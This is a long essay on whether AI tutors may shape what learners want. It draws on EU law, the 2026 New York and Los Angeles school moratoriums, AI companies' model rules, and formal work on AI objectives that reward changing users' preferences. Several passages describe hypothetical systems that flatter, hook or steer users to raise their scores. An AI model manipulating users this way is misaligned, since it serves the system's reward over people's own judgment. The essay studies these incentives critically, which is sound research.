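One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The firm need not have intended to distort anyone's behaviour, as long as the technique has that effect. Another ban covers exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or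 social or economic situation, and it also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. A tutor that made a lonely twelve-year-old so dependent that she stopped sleeping might break both bans, but one that tells Ana it is sure of her comes nowhere near breaking either.

The remaining ban applies without proof of harm. It forbids the use of AI to infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. It rules out at least some of the attention-monitoring cameras that Richter criticised, namely those that infer pupils' interest from their faces. But the European Commission, in its 2025 guidelines, interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover a tutor that infers from Ana's words that she is discouraged and chooses that moment to say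 it is sure she can do it.

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States went further, though only for a year. The NYC Mayor's Office announced a moratorium on generative AI for the nearly 600,000 pupils through eighth grade (*Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The ban includes AI tutors, and officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 programs already in use (Chalkbeat, *NYC's new school AI ban explained*, 2026). Gould reports an exception for assistive technology for pupils with disabilities and those learning English (*NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, 2026).

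The city will allow high school AI pilots with at most 50,000 pupils and bars companion chatbots in every grade, according to the announcement reprinted in *Mayor Zohran Kwame Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar H. Samuels today announced* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). Teachers may still plan lessons with approved AI tools, but Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that they may not use AI to grade work or counsel pupils in a crisis.

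The mayor's reasons were partly about whom to trust. In the transcript *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), he says he has yet to see a study showing that AI benefits younger pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. Inon's worry about Kahoot! is similar. The mayor's concern is a good reason to want better evidence, but it doesn't show that the tutors do harm.

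Los Angeles barred all of its roughly 378,000 pupils from using generative AI on district devices, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. The district had launched its own AI platform, Ed, in 2024, but it later failed, according to Blume (2026) in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*. Los Angeles and New York City had also blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022, but were softening their positions by the following summer.

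If authority over aims belongs jointly to parents, teachers and the public, it matters how the districts reached these decisions. The Los Angeles decision surprised even the school board, Dale (2026) reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. It delighted the parents who had campaigned for it, one of whom had come to a meeting to ask for limits and gave a speech of thanks instead. By October, education experts and students had mixed reactions to it, according to LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026).

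New York consulted people more, but only after its first draft policy caused an outcry. Mills Rodrigo recounts that the draft, from March, left most decisions to individual teachers, and that the schools chancellor admitted after the outcry that it had "missed the mark." A group that includes students, parents and educators will now study the results of the moratorium and recommend next steps. Campaigners welcomed the new policy but still want a democratic process for the longer-term policy.

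Both districts have decided which pupils may use AI, but have said much less about what a tutor may try to make them want. New York's ban on companion chatbots comes closest to addressing this, because it implies that schools shouldn't encourage pupils to want a program's company. Enforcement will also be difficult because developers are building AI into many other tools, as Klein (2026) explains in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*.

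If Ana were in eighth grade in New York, her school could not give her an AI tutor this year, and in Los Angeles her school laptop would block it. In either city she could still open the tutor on her own phone at home. Her parents would have to decide whether to allow it, probably without knowing what the firm had designed it to make her want.

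## The view that an AI should leave a learner's wants alone

A tutor that didn't try to make Ana want anything would spare her parents that worry. It would still explain algebra and help her work out what she cares about. People who hold this view needn't object to the maths teacher who tells Ana every week that she would love algebra, because they think a person may try to influence what a learner wants in ways that a machine should not.

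### Why a machine in particular

A human teacher who recommends a passion also shows what it is like to have it. Ana can see that her teacher delights in a neat proof and may bore people who don't share the interest, and she can decide whether she wants to be like that. An AI tutor's enthusiasm is a setting that somebody chose, so it doesn't show her how the passion affects a person's life.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, gives another reason, which is that people must discover their values for themselves. It compares this idea to the psychotherapy of Carl Rogers, which aimed to restore people's ability to sense their own values and act on them. An assistant that replaces the user's value judgments with its own may disempower the user, even if the intentions behind it are good.

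Sharma and colleagues call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead her into thinking the forest is scrubland. It could get the facts right but pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the forest. Or it could leave her opinion alone and draft a public comment that doesn't express it.

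For value judgments, the study rates conversations on a scale. At the harmless end, the assistant helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives. Further along, it becomes the arbiter of right and wrong, and at the far end the user hands over her moral judgment entirely. Suppose Ana has room for one more class and asks her tutor whether to take maths or art. A tutor that clarifies might ask when she last lost track of time doing either, and explain what each class leads to. An arbiter would tell her that she is obviously a mathematician and that art would waste her talent.

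The difference can be superficial. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to grade replies, and it sometimes graded identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase like "but you know best." A tutor could easily add such a phrase and still decide for Ana.

The framework is also narrower than the view it supports. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations, not shallow preferences. They don't count every change in behaviour or lost skill as disempowering. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, for example, is not disempowered in their sense. They also accept that children appropriately defer to their parents. So the framework gives grounds to condemn a tutor that taught Ana to rank achievement above friendship, but it barely applies to one that taught her to like algebra.

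"Discover" is also ambiguous. Ana can't discover a love of algebra in the sense of finding it within herself, because she doesn't have one yet. She can discover that algebra is worth caring about, but someone may have to show her. A therapist's adult client usually has values to recover, whereas a fourteen-year-old is still acquiring many of hers, and it is hard to say whether a new value is true to ones she hasn't settled. Even with adults, a conversation rarely reveals the person's own values, which is why the study mostly measured the potential for distortion.

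### Nudging at scale

The philosopher Philipp Koralus is more worried about what happens when AI influences a whole society. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) starts from a dilemma. People now face so many choices that without help they may lose agency, the ability to pursue their ends effectively. But if AI helps with everything, they may lose autonomy, because the priorities that determine where they end up will come less and less from them. He calls this "autocomplete for life."

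An employer's default pension plan is a single nudge that everyone in the office can see. AI could nudge people in every part of life and nudge each of them differently. Koralus points out that this makes it hard to hold anyone to account. If one shopper sees a warning about sugar and the next doesn't, they have no shared experience to complain about. Ana's parents could compare experiences with other parents and find nothing in common, even if the same firm was steering all their children.

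He also worries that nudges will make people worse at adapting. Every nudge relies on a model of how the world works, and the world changes. For much of the twentieth century, many workers could accept their employer's pension without thinking about it. Then pensions changed, and that became a bad habit. A new default may suit people today but leave them just as unprepared for the next change. A tutor that steered a million teenagers towards whichever subject paid best this year might leave them slow to notice when it stopped paying. Since people partly discover their values by making decisions, an adviser involved in every decision could also shape the standards by which they judge its advice.

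Koralus proposes that AI should question people as Socrates did. His model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the main questions but doesn't try to convert her. Suppose a student thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. The tutor asks about someone who looks at his watch at noon and sees that it shows noon, not realising it has stopped. Does he know that it is noon? Most people say no, and many then decide for themselves to give up the definition, though someone else raised the question.

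Koralus explains this with what he calls erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means "about questions"). A person's judgment is in equilibrium if she would keep it whichever questions she considered from an appropriate range. She doesn't have to consider them all, which would paralyse her, but she must respond to the ones that come up. Questions that help her reach this state preserve her autonomy, whoever asks them.

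Ana might say that algebra is useless to someone who draws. Her tutor could ask how she would work out the heights of a row of lampposts receding down a street. If she changes her mind after thinking about it, the new opinion is hers. But Koralus's account is about judgments, and Ana could decide that algebra is useful but dislike it as much as before. Even an ideal Socratic tutor might leave most of her tastes unchanged, which is what people who hold this view want.

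### The companies' rules

AI companies have adopted parts of the view. The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), which sets out rules for how its models should behave, contained some defaults that developers and users could override. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists one of them as "Don't try to change anyone's mind," which, taken literally, would stop a tutor from correcting Ana's algebra. The following year, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the more workable aim of helping users make their own best decisions and not steering them with an agenda.

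OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises that the company will not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a section that discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company aims for users' benefit, not for revenue or time on the site that does them no good.

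The rules for minors are stricter. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT now automatically gives users a special version if they state an age in that range or OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. This version is meant to avoid romantic talk, and it shouldn't get teenagers to lean on it emotionally or suggest that it is conscious or feels anything, so a tutor that followed these rules could not tell Ana that it had missed her.

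But the teen version of ChatGPT is far from neutral about studying. If a teenager asks for a quick answer, it can guide her through the steps instead. If she seems to be taking a shortcut on her homework, a reminder can direct her to Study Mode, which works through problems with guiding questions. Teenagers or their parents can also choose hours when Study Mode is on by default, which OpenAI says makes it easier to keep up better study habits. This is a textbook nudge. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to improve how Ana studies without making her dependent on it.

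*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Yet Sharma, McCain (both of whom worked at Anthropic) and colleagues argue for treating values as something each person discovers, rather than training assistants to embody predetermined "good" ones. The two positions may be compatible, because a model can be honest without trying to convert anyone to honesty, just as Koralus's philosophy tutor has opinions but doesn't let them interfere. Still, a model's values will probably affect what it praises and which questions it asks. Sharma and colleagues would like standard tests of the values that models express, so that people can choose an assistant knowing its values.

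Parents have reason not to rely too heavily on any of these documents. OpenAI says that users and developers can override most of the Model Spec's guidelines, so a firm that builds a tutor on one of its models has some freedom to depart from them. OpenAI also revises the rules often. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records at least five revisions between September 2025 and October 2026, the most recent of which clarified guidance on matters including human intent, memory and personalization.

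### Whether a tutor can stay out of it

Critics reply that no tutor can leave a learner's wants alone. It has to choose the next problem, set some pace, and respond somehow when a student gets an answer right. These choices affect whether the student comes to like algebra, and dull drills can shape her taste as much as lively puzzles do. Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, makes a similar argument about nudges. He thinks it is pointless to wish them away, because people always choose in some setting and the setting influences them.

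Koralus objects that Sunstein stretches the idea of choice architecture to cover everything, including a romantic moon. By the same logic, he argues, uncharted rainforest would be a kind of garden architecture. He points out that many old cities grew without a planner, and argues that a liberal government must distinguish between what it does and what it merely allows, because there are many things it has no right to stop. He adds that strong framing effects are hard to find, citing an analysis that, after correcting for publication bias (the tendency of journals to favour positive results), found no evidence that nudging works.

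This is a good reply about moons and old cities, but a tutor is more like a planned town, because somebody wrote, trained or approved every part of it. The point about weak evidence also supports both sides. If nudges hardly work, AI nudges threaten autonomy less, unless constant personal attention makes them much stronger. That is quite possible, but Koralus doesn't show it.

Someone who holds this view can still distinguish between affecting what a learner wants and aiming to change it. A tutor might give Ana a fractions problem because she hasn't mastered fractions, whether or not she ends up enjoying it. If it chose the same problem because such problems tend to make pupils keener, it would be trying to change what she wants. But a developer who learns that lavish praise leaves pupils craving more can't keep using it and claim that the aim was only to be friendly. So even the developer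 of a neutral tutor would have to monitor what pupils want, despite meaning to leave their wants alone.

A tutor that left Ana's wants alone would also have to give her the answers she wants to copy. A defender can say that the view protects her values, not her every wish. If she cares about becoming a vet, copying doesn't fit her values, and the tutor can point that out. But this reply doesn't work if she cares about nothing that algebra would help with.

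The defender could then appeal to the school's authority. The school may require Ana to do the work, and the tutor may withhold the answers on its behalf, without trying to make her enjoy it. This position is consistent but not very attractive. Ana would do the same hours of algebra and enjoy them less than she might have, and it isn't obvious that compelling someone to do work respects them more than getting them interested in it.

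Socratic questions can also steer people, as Rousseau's tutor steered Emile in the forest. Koralus accepts this and gives the example of a food delivery app. A customer in a hurry would normally order fish and vegetables, but the app asks whether he has seen what is most popular in his area today. He worries about missing out and orders that instead. Nothing in the question is false, but it leads him to a choice he wouldn't stand by on reflection.

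In the University of Oxford's *Vice-Chancellor’s Colloquium on AI Keynote Lecture*, Koralus says that a philosopher differs from a sophist in trying to find the truth together with the other person, and that no fixed sequence of questions distinguishes the two. That may be right, but Ana's parents could then read every question the tutor asked and still not know its aim. Koralus also says that a philosophy tutor's own opinions guide which questions come up, and that a beginner often can't tell what those opinions are. This may be admirable restraint in a university tutorial, but in a company's product for fourteen-year-olds it looks more like the hidden influence that Susser and colleagues warned about.

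A tester could simulate a pupil whose honest answers all pointed towards art and check whether the conversation still ended with algebra. Koralus wonders whether AI systems might need considerable autonomy of their own to be truth-seekers at all. If they do, people who want AI systems to hold back would also have to want them to be more independent.

### Contested values and a taste for algebra

The case for restraint is strongest on questions where reasonable people disagree about how to live. A tutor can teach Ana algebra without taking sides on whether she should believe in God, or how much a career matters compared with friends. So it loses little by holding back, while a bias could spread through millions of private conversations before anyone noticed. Ana defers to her parents on such matters, but that doesn't entitle software to the same deference. A tutor that holds back on these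 questions could still refuse to help her humiliate a classmate. Sharma and colleagues excluded conversations with malicious users from their analysis because they don't think a model should empower harmful aims.

A taste for algebra is different because it is not a guiding principle, few people's religion or politics forbids it, and the school has already decided that Ana will spend several hours a week on the subject. If an interesting problem makes those hours more enjoyable, it is hard to see what she has lost. But tastes also influence larger choices. If Ana is thinking of giving up maths for art, her tutor can tell her which courses she would no longer be able to take and ask what she would miss. Showing her a beautiful problem is harder to defend the night before she decides than on an ordinary day.

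## Whose judgment counts when the learner's wants change

Suppose the tutor shows Ana the beautiful problem anyway, and by June she likes algebra. Ana is the natural person to ask whether the tutor did well, but her reply in June might differ from the one she would have given in September, when she wanted to copy the answers and get back to her drawing. Somebody has to decide in September whether the tutor should serve Ana as she is then or as she might be in June.

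AI developers have this problem with any system that people use for long enough. They usually train the system to maximise a score that stands for what people want, as if people's wants never changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. An assistant that learned to maximise Alice's future satisfaction could avoid the conflict by soothing her health worries until she no longer minded what she ate. She would end up content, but the Alice who made the first request would be horrified.

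### A model in which the scores change

The standard model of acting step by step is the Markov decision process. At each step a system acts, the situation changes, and the system receives a score. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, which gives a model with five parts:

- S, the possible situations, such as which problem is on Ana's screen;
- Θ, the states of mind she could be in, each written θ;
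- A, the actions open to the tutor;
- T, a rule giving the probabilities of the next situation and the next state of mind, given the present ones and the tutor's action;
- R(s, a, s′; θ), the score that Ana in state of mind θ gives to action a when it leads from situation s to situation s′.

Because T covers θ, the tutor's action today can change how Ana scores its actions tomorrow. Because R takes any θ, Ana in one state of mind can score a lesson that happens when she is in another. In September, she can give a low score to being flattered the following June, even if she knows she will enjoy it by then.

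θ covers moods and beliefs as well as preferences, so the model may record a new θ when Ana has only learned a fact. Carroll and colleagues agree that this is an odd thing to call a change in what she wants, but they doubt that any method of learning people's preferences from their behaviour can separate beliefs from preferences cleanly.

Whether a tutor has influenced Ana depends on what would have happened otherwise, so the model compares the tutor's policy π, its rule for what to do in each situation, with an inaction policy π₀. The tutor influences Ana if P(path of θ | π) ≠ P(path of θ | π₀), meaning that her states of mind over the period have different probabilities than they would under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that best achieves it influences her. This definition of influence includes side effects the tutor doesn't intend.

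Inaction is hard to define for a tutor, since it could mean a closed laptop, a textbook or a plain worksheet. Social media researchers have compared recommender systems with a feed that shows the newest posts first, random recommendations and no platform at all. If a good textbook would have interested Ana in algebra just as much as the tutor did, the tutor had no influence compared with the textbook but a lot compared with a closed laptop.

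Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy scores best under every state of mind the person could reach. Someone then has to choose which state's scores count, and measuring the scores more accurately doesn't settle this. Treating the state of mind, θ, as one more feature of the situation and writing a single scoring rule doesn't remove the choice, because whoever writes the rule still has to specify which θ to use when scoring each lesson.

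### Ten lessons

Suppose that Ana's tutor can give only two kinds of lesson. An ordinary lesson leaves her as she is, and counts as inaction. A "push" lesson changes her for good, starting with the next lesson. Her scores are as follows:

| | Ordinary lesson | Push lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged Ana | 1 | −2 |
| Changed Ana | 0 | 3 |

Unchanged Ana would have the tutor never push, and changed Ana would have it always push, so the case is normatively ambiguous. Over ten lessons, the totals depend on who does the scoring:

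| Who scores the lessons | Ten ordinary lessons | Ten push lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Ana as she is at each lesson | 10 | 25 |
| Ana as she was at the start | 10 | −20 |
| Ana as she is at the end | 10 | 30 |

The 25 is −2 for the first push, which unchanged Ana dislikes, plus 3 for each of the other nine. The 30 is higher because final Ana, looking back, gives the first push a 3 as well. Ten ordinary lessons don't change Ana, so all three totals are 10.

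If Ana scores each lesson by what she wants at the time, H ordinary lessons give H points and H push lessons give 3H − 5. Pushing scores lower over two lessons (1 point to 2) but higher over three (4 to 3), and its lead grows with each further lesson.

These sums count a point from unchanged Ana the same as a point from changed Ana, which may be wrong. If changed Ana gave scores a third as large, 0 and 1, her preferences between lessons would be the same, but ten pushes would total 7, less than the total for ten ordinary lessons. Unchanged Ana could also exaggerate by scoring a push at −50, which would lower the total for ten pushes to −23. Changed Ana could raise her own scores in reply, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest would never end.

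They also describe a case in which adding up scores as they are given recommends something that every version of the person opposes. Before the change, she scores inaction 5 and influence 0. After it, she scores inaction 25 and influence 20. Both versions prefer inaction, but ten steps of inaction total 50, while ten steps of influence total 180, because the influence makes her give higher scores. A tutor could raise its total the same way by putting Ana in such a good mood that she liked everything more, including the things she liked least.

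### Two pupils with the same scores

The numbers for Ana's ten lessons fit at least two stories.

In one of them, ordinary lessons are worksheets, and Ana scores them 1 because they are quick. In a push lesson, the tutor asks her why two odd numbers always add up to an even one, and won't accept ten examples as an answer. She finds this tiresome and scores it −2. Then she sees why, and from then on she wants to know why things are true. Worksheets now bore her, so she scores them 0, and she scores proofs 3.

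In the other, the tutor in a push lesson gushes over every line she types. At first she finds this embarrassing and scores the lesson −2, but soon she is working for the praise. She then scores a lesson without it 0, because it feels cold, and a lesson with it 3.

The model has the same numbers for both pupils, so a rule based only on the model must treat them alike. Pushing both gets one of them hooked on flattery, and giving both ordinary lessons means the other never learns to love proofs.

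Carroll and colleagues compare two people, Bob and Diana, whose wants change. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he scores at −100 before he becomes a conspiracy theorist and at 100 afterwards. Diana, tired and scrolling on her couch, doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she is up and energised, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. She scores the nudging as Bob scores the conspiracy theories, at −100 before the change and 100 after it. Most people would side with the earlier Bob and many with the later Diana, though one could reasonably say that Diana has a right to be left alone.

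The model arguably leaves out too much. It doesn't record, for example, whether the tutor was honest or whether Ana had to think. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, and suggest that the scores could also cover people's meta-preferences, though Ana may have none to record. They also think it would be very hard in practice to get people to express everything that matters, so systems will often give similar scores to cases that differ morally. This seems right, and it may explain why philosophers of education have looked instead at whether the pupil saw a reason, did the work herself or could trust her teacher.

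*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people whose answers to moral questions change over time. If someone's answers change because she has stopped weighing all the information in front of her, an AI system should probably go by her earlier ones. If they change because she is still working out what she thinks, the later answers are better. A developer who doesn't know the cause can't tell which answers to follow.

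### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could give an AI system. In the table, Σ sums over the lessons, and aₜ is the tutor's action in lesson t. Ana's state of mind is θₜ at that lesson, θ₀ at the start and θₑ at the end. P₀ stands for probabilities if the tutor does nothing. Only Ana's state of mind changes in this example, so R(s, a, s′; θ) shortens to R(a; θ). When outcomes depend on chance, the tutor maximises the expected value.

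| Objective | What the tutor maximises | What it does with unchanged Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(aₜ; θₜ) | Pushes (25 against 10) |
| Final reward | Σ R(aₜ; θₑ) | Pushes (30 against 10) |
| Initial reward | Σ R(aₜ; θ₀) | Gives ordinary lessons (10 against −20) |
| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) R(aₜ; θ) | Gives ordinary lessons, unless she would have changed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(aₜ; θₜ), using only policies that leave the probabilities of her path of θ as they are under inaction | Gives ordinary lessons |
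| Myopic reward | R(aₜ; θₜ), for the present lesson only | Gives ordinary lessons (1 against −2) |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(aₜ; θ*), where θ* is a state of mind the developer picks | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No sum; it looks for a policy that no version of Ana scores below inaction, and that can't be bettered for one version without costing another | Gives ordinary lessons |

Real-time reward lets Ana judge each lesson as the person she is when she takes it, which seems right, but it also rewards the tutor for turning her into somebody who gives higher scores. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to using this kind of reward.

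Final reward is based on the idea that people see things more clearly in hindsight. It gives a tutor even more freedom, because the judgment of the Ana who disliked the first push doesn't count. Pushing is worthwhile even for a single lesson, since final Ana scores one push at 3 and one ordinary lesson would have scored 1. Final reward judges a change by later approval, which is a weakness because the tutor helps shape the wants behind that approval.

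### Sticking with the first Ana

The opposite policy is to fix the scores at the start and ignore any later change. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives an argument that might support it. Parfit borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If the young man thinks those later values are worthless, Parfit argues, it would be irrational for him to give them the same weight as his present ones. He need not avoid signing a petition just because it might embarrass him in middle age. Likewise, if Ana despises people who live for praise, she need not count the pleasure she would later take in being praised.

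The argument is weaker for a taste like Ana's. It covers desires that rest on a judgment about what is worth wanting, and Ana may never have judged that algebra isn't worth liking. She may also expect to grow wiser. Parfit replies that if someone can predict a particular change of mind and thinks it will be for the better, she has in effect changed her mind already. But Ana can expect to be wiser at twenty without knowing what she will be wiser about. Parfit's view also concerns what a person has reason to do at each moment, so on that view Ana should act on her new values once she has them. Under the initial reward objective, the tutor would keep serving her old ones.

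This can lead to what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Suppose a developer records Ana's scores in a week when she craves praise. The tutor will then flatter her, because she scores flattery highly. If a summer of drawing ended the craving, the best policy by those old scores would be to bring it back, whatever she now said. Recording new scores every term may not help, because a pupil who still craves praise would say she likes the tutor as it is. In a similar example, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a man who endorses his own unhealthy habits of thought, and it keeps encouraging those habits when he might otherwise have come to question them.

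The chatbot holds its user back by agreeing with him, but a system can also hold someone back by obstructing her. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking video game in which a robot helps a human player who enjoys a job more each time she does it. At first she cares only about serving soup. A robot that maximises scores based on her initial wants has an incentive to keep her from ever putting an onion in the pot, because she might come to enjoy it. If the scores instead follow her wants as they change, the robot has an incentive to block the plates until she takes up onions, because each soup needs three onions and a player who likes adding them has more to enjoy.

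Fixing the scores at the start doesn't even guarantee that the person stays the same, as Parfit's own case shows. He writes that from the age of seven to twenty-four he wanted most to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He did stop, though he thought no less of poetry. He asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and says that most of us would find that hard to believe.

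In the version by Carroll and colleagues, Derek still has the ambition to be a poet but doesn't act on it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would hate being a poet. An assistant that maximises Derek's initial scores makes him a poet and keeps him writing, even though he now scores each step at −10. It changes what he wants in order to satisfy his earlier wants. More strangely, an assistant with the final reward objective keeps Derek writing until the last step and then leaves him alone. Apparently he then recovers his ambition in time to look back on the poetry with approval.

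### What would have happened anyway

Two of the objectives are meant to leave room for people to grow, so they take into account how the person would have changed without the AI system. In the ten lessons, Ana wouldn't have changed without the tutor, so natural shifts reward gives the same totals as initial reward. But suppose a friend in the maths club would have changed her mind by the sixth lesson anyway. Natural shifts reward then scores the first five lessons by what Ana originally wanted and the last five by what she wants after the change. The best plan is five ordinary lessons followed by five push lessons, for a total of 5 + 15 = 20.

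Natural shifts reward avoids lock-in, but it measures the tutor against the standards Ana would have had without the tutor. If she would have kept copying answers forever, the tutor must serve an Ana who copies answers. Natural shifts reward can also create an incentive to influence people. Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so optimizing this reward makes him a poet too.

Constrained real-time reward closes that gap by ruling out any policy that alters the person's path. Derek's assistant leaves him alone. Ana's tutor could share her new interest once the friend had sparked it, but could do nothing to make it arise sooner or more likely. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is the only optimal policy under this objective. They acknowledge that influence may be the main purpose of some systems, such as educational assistants.

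Under privileged reward, the tutor's behavior depends on which θ* the developer picks. The tutor gives ordinary lessons if he picks unchanged Ana, but pushes her to change if he picks changed Ana. He could instead imagine an ideal Ana who is calm, impartial and fully informed. Philosophers have proposed judges of this kind, but one of them, Roderick Firth, thought that such a judge would have to be omniscient. No developer can collect scores from an ideal Ana, so he would have to guess them, and his own opinion of algebra would probably influence the guess a good deal.

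### Planning fewer lessons ahead

Under real-time reward, pushing Ana increases the tutor's reward only from the third lesson, so a tutor that planned two lessons ahead would leave her alone. It might therefore seem enough for developers to keep the planning horizon short.

This does remove some kinds of influence. If it takes twenty lessons to make a pupil dependent on her tutor, a system that never looks more than five lessons ahead during training can't learn to do it deliberately. Influence also tends to lower her scores at first, and a short horizon may leave no time to make up the loss, which hardly matters over a long one. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which the person can change only once and can't change back. A system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will change her if her long-run average score is higher after the change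 than it could ever be without it. Changed Ana averages 3 a lesson and unchanged Ana averages 1, so even if unchanged Ana scored her first push at −1,000, a tutor planning 502 lessons would still push her.

But some influence is rewarded immediately, as flattery often is. If unchanged Ana rather liked the gushing and scored it 2, a tutor with the myopic objective would start gushing in the first lesson. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now and leaves readers disillusioned later. A system that looks one step ahead can't account for the later disillusionment, which is partly why YouTube experimented with longer horizons. But with a longer horizon, a system might discover how to get viewers addicted. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is the best policy over any odd number of steps and never over an even number.

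It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is looking. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time by predicting how long the viewer would keep watching in that session. If developers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session. The same would be true of a tutor that chooses only its next message, based on how likely Ana is to come back next week.

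### No version worse off

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability," meaning that every version of the person scores the tutor's policy at least as highly as inaction. If EU(π; θ) is the total score that Ana expects to give policy π when she is in state of mind θ, and π₀ is inaction, the condition is EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(π₀; θ) for every θ she could reach. ParetoUD then picks a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of her and at least as good for the rest.

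The condition forbids even one push. Unchanged Ana scores ten ordinary lessons at 10, and replacing one of them with a push lowers her total by 3, to 7. Changed Ana would score the same plan at 3, which is better than the 0 she would give inaction, but unchanged Ana has a veto. The veto protects the pupil who would have learned to love flattery, but it also stops the other pupil from learning to love proofs.

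The condition allows some influence. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the Taylor who cooks and the Taylor who teaches all agree that staying undecided is worst, so an AI system may persuade Taylor into either career. If Ana had said in September that she would like to be someone who enjoys proofs, and had scored a push at 2, the tutor could push her too. So the condition is much more useful for a learner who has already begun to aspire to something than for one who hasn't.

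The condition also gives a veto to versions of Ana who may never exist. It covers every state of mind she could reach under some policy, including a terrible one. Suppose that enough flattery could lead Ana to score an interesting problem lower than a worksheet. The flattered Ana's objection would be enough to rule out the interesting problem, even if the tutor would never flatter anyone. A developer could exclude this version of Ana, but only by deciding that her judgment shouldn't count.

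Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction may often be the only policy that passes their test, and say that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran conclude from this that caution alone makes alignment trivial, and that we also need some standard for judging changes in what people want. Carroll and colleagues would rather look for acceptable compromises than for a perfect objective. They point out that people help one another without a theory of how to serve someone who is changing.

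### Giving each Ana a weight

Another possibility is to let earlier and later selves share the decision. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew develops this idea for governments that nudge their citizens in *Nudging for changing selves* (2023). He starts from the proposal that a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it both beforehand and afterwards. Carroll and colleagues' condition extends this proposal to whole policies. Pettigrew then gives a case in which approval at both times isn't enough to make a nudge legitimate.

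A man without children is deciding whether to adopt. He now values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, he will value them at only 12 and 8. So he prefers being a parent now, and would still prefer it after adopting. But adopting would take him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12, and Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong to nudge him into it.

The nudge passes the test of unambiguous desirability because neither version of the man would rather have stayed childless. Under the same test, a good teacher may not push Ana, but a tutor may turn a girl who already likes maths into a perfectionist, as long as she prefers maths to everything else both before and after. This holds even if she ends up enjoying all of it much less. We can see what is wrong with that only by comparing one self's scores with another's, which Carroll and colleagues were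 trying to avoid.

Pettigrew compares the options by taking a weighted average of their value to the man's present and future selves. If the man gives his present self three times as much weight as his future self, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 to him. Staying childless is worth 120, because in that life his values don't change. A nudge is legitimate if the averages favour it both before and after, and this one fails that test.

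We can do the same for Ana by taking the ten-lesson totals as the value she puts on the whole course. Beforehand, with three quarters of the weight on unchanged Ana, ten pushes are worth ¾ × −20 + ¼ × 30 = −7.5 to her, while ordinary lessons are worth 10. Afterwards, if changed Ana gives herself three quarters of the weight, the pushes are worth 17.5 and she is glad of them. The tutor still shouldn't push, because the push has to pass at both times and it fails beforehand.

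The method can also permit surprising nudges. Pettigrew describes another man who values staying childless at 12 and being a parent at 8, but who would value being a parent at 128 once he was one. With the same weights, adopting scores 38 and staying childless 12, so the government may nudge him to adopt. His future self gets only a quarter of the weight, but values parenthood so highly that adopting still scores higher. Pettigrew had earlier thought that such a nudge seemed wrong, and many people will still think so. The method would likewise permit a tutor to steer Ana toward anything it could make her wildly enthusiastic about.

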